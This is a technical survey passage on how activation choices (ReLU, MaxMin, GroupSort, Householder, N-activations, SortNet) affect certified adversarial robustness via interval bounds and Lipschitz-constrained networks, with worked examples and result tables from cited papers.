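The looseness comes from the linear layers, which combine neurons as if they varied independently. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

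z₁ = 2 + x, which lies in [2, 3]
z₂ = 2 − x, which lies in [1, 2]

ReLU leaves the intervals [2, 3] and [1, 2] unchanged. Adding them gives [3, 5], but the true sum is always 4 because x cancels out. With a sigmoid, the output intervals are [0.88, 0.95] and [0.73, 0.88], which add up to [1.61, 1.83], while the true range is [1.68, 1.76].

SiLU and GELU need slightly more care because they dip below zero before rising. On [−3, 0], for example, SiLU is −0.14 at −3 and 0 at 0, but falls to −0.28 in between. Checking the bottom of the dip as well as the two ends makes the interval exact again.

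### Training on the worst case

Gowal and colleagues take the lower limit of the correct class's logit and the upper limit of every other logit. They then minimise

κ · ℓ(actual logits) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3 with limits [2, 4], and its only rival has a logit of 2 with limits [1, 3]. The ordinary loss is 0.31, but the worst-case loss, computed from 2 and 3, is 1.31. Training can lower it by moving the intervals apart or by narrowing them. To keep training stable, Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target.

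This increased the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%.

Certified training lowers clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retuned the main methods on one convolutional ReLU network, which reaches 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on PGD examples.

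| ε | Training | Clean images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.7 | 35.9 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |

Tighter bounds don't reliably improve training. CROWN-IBP, which adds linear relaxation to IBP, certified 57.1% at 2/255 but only 32.6% at 8/255, where plain IBP did better. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss, which tighter relaxations can make less smooth and more sensitive. An activation that is easy to enclose between lines is therefore not necessarily easy to train. IBP is still at the core of all the leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

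### Why ReLU neurons switch off

The table shows how wide three intervals are after passing through different activations. Each starts out 3 wide.

| Activation | [−4, −1] | [−1, 2] | [1, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus | 0.30 | 1.81 | 2.70 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

IBP pushes neurons towards being off, because a ReLU that is always off passes no uncertainty to the next layer, while one that is always on passes all of it. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that more than 95% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable, while most neurons in an IBP-trained one stayed off under all allowed perturbations of a given image.

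A neuron that is off for an image contributes nothing to the network's output and passes no gradient back, so that image doesn't update its weights. The neuron may still be on for other images, but if too many neurons are off, the network loses capacity.

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) dealt with this without changing the activation. They added batch normalisation to every layer, which moves the intervals back towards zero, and early in training they used a penalty that balances the number of active and inactive neurons.

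They also changed the starting weights. In an untrained ReLU network, each layer with n inputs multiplies the average interval width by

(n/2) · (average absolute weight)

With a standard initialization, this factor is 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. The formula includes ½ because ReLU initially halves the width on average. Tanh has a slope close to 1 around zero and reduces the width much less, so it would need different starting weights.

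### Rewarding stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues had a different aim, which was to help exact verifiers. These have to split unstable neurons into separate cases, so the method adds a penalty for each neuron with limits l and u:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The penalty is 0.76 for [−1, 2] and almost −1 for both [−4, −1] and [1, 4], so the method rewards neurons that are always on as much as those that are always off.

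Xiao and colleagues added this penalty to adversarial training and gave the verifier 120 seconds per image. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Data and ε | Clean images | Under PGD | Proved robust | Average solving time with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 91.6 → 94.3 | 0.49 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.8 → 97.3 | 91.6 → 92.1 | 78.0 → 80.7 | 2.78 s |
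| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6 → 61.1 | 51.6 → 49.9 | 45.5 → 45.9 | 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7 → 40.5 | 31.3 → 26.8 | 7.1 → 20.3 | 22.3 s |

The penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the share of inputs proved robust almost triples, even though accuracy under PGD falls. The network probably became easier to verify without becoming more robust, and it lost ten percentage points of clean accuracy.

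Sparse weights helped verification more than stable neurons did. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier could prove only 19% of images safe after adversarial training alone, even with an hour per image. Pushing small weights to zero raised this to 89% with a limit of two minutes per image. Gowal and colleagues later did better with interval training, reaching 92.0% at ε = 0.3, compared with 80.7% for sparse weights and stable neurons together.

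### ParamRamp: a second flat side

Lyu and colleagues tried to give neurons another way to become stable. The simplest form of their activation, ParamRamp, is a bounded ReLU with a cap r learned separately for each neuron. A neuron whose whole interval lies above r always outputs r, so it can contribute to the answer without passing on any uncertainty. The same shape did little as an empirical defence. In certified training, however, the loss counts the full width of every interval that isn't on a flat part, so the network benefits only if training moves its neurons onto the flat parts.

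Completely flat parts block gradients, so Lyu and colleagues also tried giving them a slope of 0.01, either fixed or decreasing to zero during training. For comparison, they made the same change to ReLU, which turns it into a leaky ReLU. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, with IBP as the verifier and the same network throughout.

| Activation | IBP training, 2/255 | IBP training, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP training, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP training, 8/255 |
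|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.8 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 33.1 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 48.0 | 31.0 | 53.3 | 31.5 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope falling to 0 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 53.2 | 27.7 |
| ParamRamp, flat | 46.9 | 31.1 | 54.3 | 34.8 |
| ParamRamp, slope 0.01 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 53.8 | 34.0 |
| ParamRamp, slope falling to 0 | 52.2 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 34.8 |

With IBP training, the last version beats ReLU by 7.4 and 3.6 points. Leaky ReLU achieves part of that gain, so some of it probably comes from letting gradients through. With CROWN-IBP training, the gains shrink to 0.3 and 1.8 points. Lyu and colleagues copied the ReLU figures from earlier papers instead of retraining those networks, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

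Shi and colleagues' results also weaken the case for ParamRamp. With batch normalisation and better starting weights, their plain ReLU network reached 35.0% at 8/255 after 160 passes through the data. ParamRamp's best result, with a tighter verifier, was 34.9%. The network designs differ, but the similar results suggest that ParamRamp and the training changes address the same problem. ParamRamp might still help when combined with the newer training method.

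### Thresholds that tighten a Lipschitz bound

Flat regions also help when the certificate comes from a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound that holds everywhere but is usually loose. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) computes a separate bound around each image. It uses intervals to find the neurons whose output can't change there, then removes those neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices.

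Their activation, ReLUθ, has a learned cap for each neuron, like the flat version of ParamRamp. In their toy example, each of the first two layers multiplies three numbers by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds the results. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3 = 15.6. Around the input (1, −1, 0), with perturbations of up to 0.1 in ℓ2, the first neuron's pre-activation is at least 2.7 and the second's is at most −1.8. With a cap of 1, both outputs are constant, so only the third neuron in each layer can vary and the local bound is 1. With plain ReLU, the first neuron still varies, so the bound is 3 × 3 × √2 = 12.7.

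The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 36/255. BCP and GloRo are earlier training methods based on global Lipschitz bounds. MaxMin is an activation that sorts neurons in pairs.

| Method | Activation | Clean images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| GloRo with local bound | ReLUθ | 76.4 | 51.3 |
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7 | 51.3 |
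| BCP with local bound | ReLUθ | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| GloRo | MaxMin | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| BCP with local bound | MaxMin with thresholds | 77.4 | 60.7 |

The local method raises certified accuracy by 2 to 3 points over ReLU baselines and clean accuracy by at least 5. Most of the certified gain depends on training with the local bound, since applying it to an already trained BCP network added only half a point. But the method also changes the activation and adds a loss term that pushes neurons onto the flat parts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the thresholds contribute. Switching to MaxMin made a larger difference than adding thresholds to ReLU.

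### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A KAN's learned curves can rise and fall many times, so IBP needs each curve's lowest and highest values over the interval, not just its values at the ends. Meymani and Razavi-Far trained three KAN designs with IBP, raising ε to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the best had 16.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 54.6% for the best adversarially trained KAN. The IBP-trained network's certified accuracy at 8/255 therefore can't exceed 16.3%, which is less than half of what ReLU networks achieve.

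The interval loss seems to have had little effect, since clean accuracy fell by less than a point for one design and rose for another. By comparison, IBP training lowered the clean accuracy of Mao and colleagues' ReLU network by 24 points at a perturbation radius of only 2/255.

Meymani and Razavi-Far report certified accuracy only for randomised smoothing, not for interval bounds, and their smoothing figures are doubtful. For one network, they report an average certified radius of 1.18, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 64 runs per image. Even if all 64 runs agree, the largest radius they can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 0.32.

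Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber (2025), in *Training and Verifying Robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, used Lipschitz constants instead. Their GloroKAN approximates local Lipschitz constants from the pieces of each spline during training, and is nearly as robust as adversarially trained KANs. These approximate constants aren't guaranteed upper bounds, so they can't prove robustness by themselves. For verification, Heiderich and colleagues propose a separate method based on algebraic geometry, which relies on splines being made of polynomials.

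### Why ReLU is still the usual choice

ReLU has two advantages. Its neurons can switch off completely, which softplus neurons never do, and exact verifiers can split it into two linear cases after training. ReLU is also used partly out of habit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) gives its interval formulas for any activation that never decreases, then assumes ReLU. *Position* (2025) describes the move beyond ReLU in bound-based methods as recent, but Gowal and colleagues' rule already covered sigmoid and tanh in 2018.

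Theory doesn't single out ReLU either. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with arbitrarily tight interval bounds. Later work extended this to a wider class of activations, as *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) notes. These results don't show that training will find such networks.

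There still seems to be no controlled comparison of certified accuracy between networks with ReLU and networks with smooth activations. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) comes closest, replacing ReLU with softplus and adding an interval-based term to FGSM training. This prevented the sudden collapse in robustness that FGSM training can cause, but the experiment measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. Sigmoid and tanh would be worth testing because they are nearly flat for large positive and negative inputs, although their small slopes there could slow training.

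Any comparison of activations would have to tune the training separately for each one. Using ReLU throughout, Mao and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 52.9% to 56.0% through better tuning, corrected code and a common verifier. That gain is about as large as most gains reported for new activations.

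## Which activations suit networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound?

Activations that don't shorten the gradient suit these networks best. Most use MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs. ReLU is a poor choice in ordinary layers, although it can work well inside residual ones. Newer alternatives have improved only slightly on MaxMin's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, no activation that acts on one neuron at a time is enough, and the better designs compare many neurons at once.

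These networks limit the Lipschitz constant L by design, so a bound on it is known before training starts. Certifying an image then requires no verifier and only one run of the network, whereas randomised smoothing takes thousands.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

If L is the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, a perturbation δ can move the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. Let m be the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. To close it, an attacker can lower the highest score by a and raise the runner-up by b, where a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The sum a + b is largest when a = b, and it then equals √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

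‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L)

The most common test radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14. With L = 1, certifying an image at that radius requires a margin of 0.2. This small radius lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

A large margin guarantees little robustness if L is large or unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only about 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

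### Why every layer usually gets a limit of 1

Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so designers lose nothing by fixing L at 1. Since L can't exceed the product of the layers' constants, the simplest way to keep it at 1 is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz.

For a linear layer, this means the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, is at most 1. For an activation that acts on each neuron separately, it means the slope stays between −1 and 1.

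ReLU and tanh meet this condition exactly, and sigmoid meets it with a margin. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that some earlier work listed the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, although it is ¼. In a network with five sigmoid layers, that mistake would make the bound on L 1,024 times too large and the certified radius 1,024 times too small.

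### How ReLU shortens the gradient

A 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten a score's gradient during backpropagation but can never lengthen it. ReLU shortens the gradient whenever a neuron is off, because that neuron's part of it becomes zero. If each layer removes half of the gradient's squared length, about 3% of the length is left after ten layers.

An ordinary network can make up for this with larger weights, but a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound can't, because its weights are limited. Its early layers then train slowly. Its scores also change too little from one image to another, which keeps the margins and certified radii small.

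The ideal score for certification would be the distance to the decision boundary, since it would give the largest possible certified radius. This distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have a largest singular value of at most 1 can have such a gradient only if the network is linear. The same is true for any activation that is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each neuron separately. With ReLU, the gradient keeps its full length only if every neuron that affects the output is on, and a ReLU network with all its neurons on is linear.

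Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict when they trained networks on MNIST with L limited to 10. The ReLU network's actual stretching factor on the training images was closer to 8, while a network with their own activation came much nearer to 10. Under tighter limits, ReLU neurons were also on more often. In the worst case, about 10% were on for every training image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

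### MaxMin and GroupSort

Their own activation, GroupSort, divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin:

MaxMin(z₁, z₂) = (max(z₁, z₂), min(z₁, z₂))

Sorting each pair in descending order turns (1, 3) into (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) unchanged. Because sorting only rearranges the numbers, backpropagation through it only rearranges the entries of the gradient, whose length stays the same. This property is called gradient norm preservation.

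Like k-winners-take-all, GroupSort compares neurons with one another, but it keeps all their values. Two neurons in a group change places only when their values are equal, so the output doesn't jump. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU. For example, sorting z together with a constant 0 gives max(z, 0).

The function |x| shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. Let the first layer map x to the pair

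(x/√2, −x/√2)

Its two weights have a combined length of 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. MaxMin puts the larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). An output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns

|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|

ReLU sets the negative number to zero, leaving one neuron with the value |x|/√2. With both output weights equal to 1/√2, the network returns |x|/2. No other weights within the limits let this two-layer ReLU network produce a steeper symmetric V. At any x, half of the gradient's squared length goes to a neuron that is off.

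Anil and colleagues also tested how well networks could learn a cone, a function whose slope is 1 in every direction away from its tip. A network that learned the cone perfectly would score 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

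Sorting the whole layer gives perfect scores here, but Anil and colleagues found it harder to train than MaxMin on other tasks.

The linear layers have to preserve the gradient too, so Anil and colleagues required every singular value to be 1, not just the largest. They enforced this with a repeated correction that turns each singular value s into

s · (1 + ½(1 − s²))

Successive corrections raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Training used two or three corrections per step, and at least 15 at the end.

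### Which functions can these networks represent?

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as closely as desired, on a closed and bounded region. This follows because a MaxMin network can compute the larger or smaller of any two functions that MaxMin networks can compute, and can match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take at two points.

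The theorem doesn't cover the networks people use for ℓ2 certificates. From the second layer on, it requires the absolute weights of each neuron to add up to at most 1, whereas practical networks limit the singular values of every weight matrix. The proof puts two networks side by side, which stacks their first matrices and can raise the largest singular value from 1 to √2. Anil and colleagues left the case of limited singular values open.

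Nor does the theorem give the size of network required. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, supplied an estimate in November 2026 for MaxMin networks with the same kind of weight limit. For a function of q inputs with smoothness α, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, an error of at most η takes a number of weights proportional to

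η^(−q/α)

For α of at least 1, the Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed limit however small η becomes. With two inputs and α = 2, halving the error doubles the number of weights. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the error would multiply the number of weights by 2^1536, so the estimate is useful only for problems with few inputs. González-Sanz and colleagues apply it to regression and to flow matching, a method of generating data, rather than to robustness.

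Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that MaxMin can't represent exactly when every layer has limited singular values. It is shaped like a stretched letter N:

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½

The proof uses the fact that MaxMin is equivalent to rotating a pair of neurons, taking the absolute value of one, and rotating again. An absolute value folds the number line, which brings points on opposite sides of the fold closer together. Later layers can't restore the lost distance because they are 1-Lipschitz. But the average slope of N(x) approaches 1 over long distances, so a network that computes it can't shrink those distances by much.

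The argument needs inputs that are very far apart, but image data is bounded. Over a restricted range, absolute values can reproduce the function exactly. For example, N(x) = ||x + ½| − 1| − ½ for all x ≥ −1.5. Prach and Lampert therefore also trained three-layer networks to fit the function between −3 and 3. The MaxMin network still had a visible error after 1,000 passes through the data.

### ReLU inside a residual layer

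A residual layer adds its input to its output. Some 1-Lipschitz networks use residual layers of the form

x → x − τ·Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

where W has a largest singular value of at most 1 and τ is between 0 and 2. If σ is 1-Lipschitz and never decreases, the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz.

This changes what ReLU can do. With two neurons, τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer computes

(x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁), x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁)) = (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂))

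MaxMin suits networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. In layers with a residual connection, the connection still passes the full gradient back when the ReLU is off. Anil and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these layers because it assumes layers without residual connections.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) used this construction to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues take the result as evidence that the residual connection is enough to overcome ReLU's limitation.

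However, the result puts no limit on the network's first matrix, as long as the network as a whole is 1-Lipschitz. Practical networks limit that matrix as well, and Murari and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover them. A second theorem covers a design with explicit limits on every part. This design needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, but it requires additional linear maps between the residual layers.

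Classifiers have one output per class, and Brau and colleagues know of no full equivalent of these theorems for several outputs.

### Householder activations

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, made MaxMin adjustable. If the two pre-activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, MaxMin reflects the point across the diagonal whenever z₂ is larger than z₁. A Householder activation does the same with a line that the network learns:

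σ(z) = z if v·z > 0, and z − 2(v·z)v otherwise

The vector v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the line. With v = (1/√2, −1/√2) the function is MaxMin, and with v = (0, 1) it returns (z₁, |z₂|). A reflection preserves lengths, so the gradient keeps its length on both sides of the line. The reflection leaves points on the line fixed, so the function is continuous. Singla and colleagues proved that any continuous, piecewise linear activation that preserves the gradient's length has to switch between neighbouring pieces by such a reflection.

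They learned one angle for each pair of channels, starting from MaxMin. They also subtracted a multiple of m/√2 from the loss on correctly classified images, to reward larger certified radii. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at a radius of 36/255.

| Network depth | MaxMin | Householder | Householder with margin reward | Gain from activation | Gain from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
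| 5 | 59.18 | 60.12 | 60.37 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 60.86 | 61.52 | 62.57 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 61.92 | 62.96 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 61.87 | 61.76 | 62.63 | −0.11 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 60.17 | 61.50 | 61.98 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 59.06 | 59.90 | 60.64 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 35 | 58.50 | 61.05 | 61.30 | 2.55 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 54.39 | 58.12 | 59.04 | 3.73 | 0.92 |

The activation helps most in the deepest networks, but those are less accurate than shallower ones. Choosing the best depth gives 61.87% with MaxMin and 61.92% with Householder activations, a difference of five test images out of 10,000. The margin reward then adds about one point. At a radius of 108/255, the best results are 31.1% with either activation and 36.0% with the reward, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the reward.

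To explain the small gains, Prach and Lampert cite earlier work showing that Householder and MaxMin networks can represent exactly the same functions, since a Householder activation is MaxMin with rotations around it. The larger gains in deep networks therefore probably come from easier training.

On CIFAR-100, a change to the last layer mattered much more than the activation. Earlier designs kept the weights for the 100 classes at right angles to one another, so adjusting one class meant adjusting the other 99. Singla and colleagues dropped this requirement and kept only the rule that each class's weights have length 1. They then certified an image with the smallest value, over the other classes i, of

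(score of the top class − score of class i) / ‖w_top − w_i‖

where w_top and w_i are the two classes' weights. In the 15-layer network, this raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. Householder activations then added 0.5 points and the margin reward another 0.6.

### N-activations and learned splines

Prach and Lampert turned their N-shaped function into an activation with two learned bends, θ₁ ≤ θ₂:

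σ(z) = z − 2θ₁ for z ≤ θ₁, −z for θ₁ ≤ z ≤ θ₂, and z − 2θ₂ for z ≥ θ₂

This activation's slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves the gradient's length. Networks that use it can provably represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function with one input, one output and finitely many pieces.

They compared it with MaxMin in three kinds of 1-Lipschitz network. AOL rescales the weights, SOC makes the linear layers preserve lengths, and CPL uses the residual layer described above. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

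| Layer type | Clean, MaxMin | Clean, N-activation | Certified at 36/255, MaxMin | Certified at 36/255, N-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 72.7 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| CPL | 74.9 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| SOC | 74.5 | 74.5 | 62.3 | 62.2 |

The N-activation scored slightly higher in seven of nine comparisons, including those on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Prach and Lampert concluded that a lack of expressiveness may not matter much in practice.

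Starting values mattered far more. The results above come from networks where half the N-activations started as absolute values and half as the identity, which is equivalent to MaxMin apart from rotations. When all of them started as the identity, certified accuracy fell from 60.7% to 51.2% with AOL but stayed at 63.0% with CPL, presumably because CPL layers already contain a ReLU.

The N-activation is a restricted kind of spline with straight segments. Other researchers have let 1-Lipschitz networks learn more general splines. According to Prach and Lampert, earlier work had proved that splines with three segments are enough for functions of one input, but they are hard to train. One team used three learning rates and extra loss terms. The N-activation fixes the slopes at 1, −1 and 1, so the network learns only the positions of the two bends, which still needed a lower learning rate than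 the weights.

Replacing ReLU with MaxMin makes a much larger difference than any of these refinements. It added about nine points in the GloRo results from the previous section.

### Why ℓ∞ needs more than a better curve

For ℓ∞ perturbations, every score can change by the full L‖δ‖, so the certified radius is m/(2L). A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1.

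*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this limit causes problems for even the simplest logical rules. One example is deciding whether any pixel is on in an image with d pixels, each either 0 or 1. The maximum pixel value is a 1-Lipschitz function that separates the two classes with a certified radius of ½.

A network with 1-Lipschitz linear layers and an activation that acts on one neuron at a time can't come close to this. Suppose we start from a blank image and switch on one pixel:

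1. A neuron in the first layer changes by at most the size of its weight on that pixel. Its weights add up to at most 1, so the average change over all d choices of pixel is at most 1/d.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation can't make the change larger.
3. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum, with weights that again add up to at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d. The same holds in every later layer.
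4. The two class scores therefore each change by at most 1/d on average, and their difference by at most 2/d.

This difference must be at least the sum of the margins of the blank image and the image with one pixel on. For some choice of pixel, at least one of these margins is therefore at most 1/d, which limits that image's certified radius to 1/(2d). For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006.

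The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the activation, so it also applies to absolute values, N-activations and learned splines. Preserving the gradient is therefore not enough to avoid this limit. Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many pixels are on. They also proved that these networks can hardly approximate the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. Their worst-case error is at least ½ − 1/(2d), while always answering ½ gives a worst-case error of ½.

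With ℓ2 limits, an absolute value is enough to find the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

A first layer can compute (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and an output layer with weights of 1/√2 each completes the formula. Both layers have a largest singular value of 1. With ℓ∞ limits, the first layer can compute only (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2, so the output layer would need two weights of 1, which add up to 2.

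MaxMin avoids this because it compares two neurons directly. To find the largest of d numbers, a MaxMin network compares them in pairs, then compares the larger ones in later layers. Zhang and colleagues proved that a MaxMin network needs more than log₂(d) layers to find the maximum, which is more than nine for an MNIST image. Representing every logical rule requires depth proportional to d. Earlier MaxMin networks for ℓ∞ had at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to train.

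### Distance neurons and SortNet

One alternative is to replace the weighted sum itself. An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes how far its input is from a learned point w:

y = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

Changing every input by at most ε changes this distance by at most ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz without any limit on w. If every wᵢ is −10 and b is −10, and no input is below −10, the neuron returns the largest input. It does this in one step, whereas MaxMin needs successive rounds of pairwise comparisons. Two layers of such neurons can represent any logical rule exactly.

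Zhang and colleagues' SortNet also uses the smaller values. Each neuron adds its own offsets to the inputs, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If all the weight is on the largest value, the neuron becomes an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights in a pattern that makes sorting unnecessary during training:

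wᵢ = (1 − ρ)·ρ^(i−1)

With ρ = 0.5 and sorted values of 5, 3 and 2, the weighted sum is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 3.5. Setting each value to zero with probability ρ and taking the maximum gives the same result on average, because the maximum is 5 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 2 an eighth of the time. Training therefore only requires zeroing values at random and taking the maximum.

The table compares SortNet's certified accuracy, in per cent, with that of ReLU networks trained on interval bounds. The ReLU figures for MNIST come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and those for CIFAR-10 come from Mao and colleagues' later results with MTL-IBP.

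| Data and ε | SortNet | ReLU with interval-based training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.4 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.9 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.4 | 35.4 |

When Zhang and colleagues published their results, SortNet typically beat relaxation-based methods by 3 to 6 points at both CIFAR-10 perturbation sizes. Better training has since put ReLU networks ahead at 2/255, but at 8/255 SortNet is still 5 points above Mao and colleagues' result. A GroupSort network had only trivial certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, which is consistent with the depth argument.

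SortNet was also the first of these designs to give a meaningful result on a version of ImageNet. It certified 9.5% of the images, which were reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. For this result, Zhang and colleagues put a small ordinary network on top of the SortNet layers and certified it with interval bounds.

### Where newer gains come from

Recent work on ℓ2 certificates has mostly changed parts of the network other than the activation. Brau and colleagues describe two of the newest designs, BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). BRONet builds length-preserving layers from reflections and uses a loss that stops enlarging margins once they comfortably exceed the target. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices length-preserving throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, which made it possible to train networks with billions of weights.

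Brau and colleagues report that adding training images from diffusion models has also raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. This is several times the gain from replacing MaxMin with an N-activation. Transformers have not benefited much from built-in Lipschitz bounds. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input, so these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

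A certificate's reliability also depends on the computed value of L. MaxMin introduces no rounding errors because it only rearranges numbers, but the linear layers can cause problems. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check of GloRo's original code that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Gram iteration, an alternative to the power method, approaches the singular value from above, so stopping it early only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.
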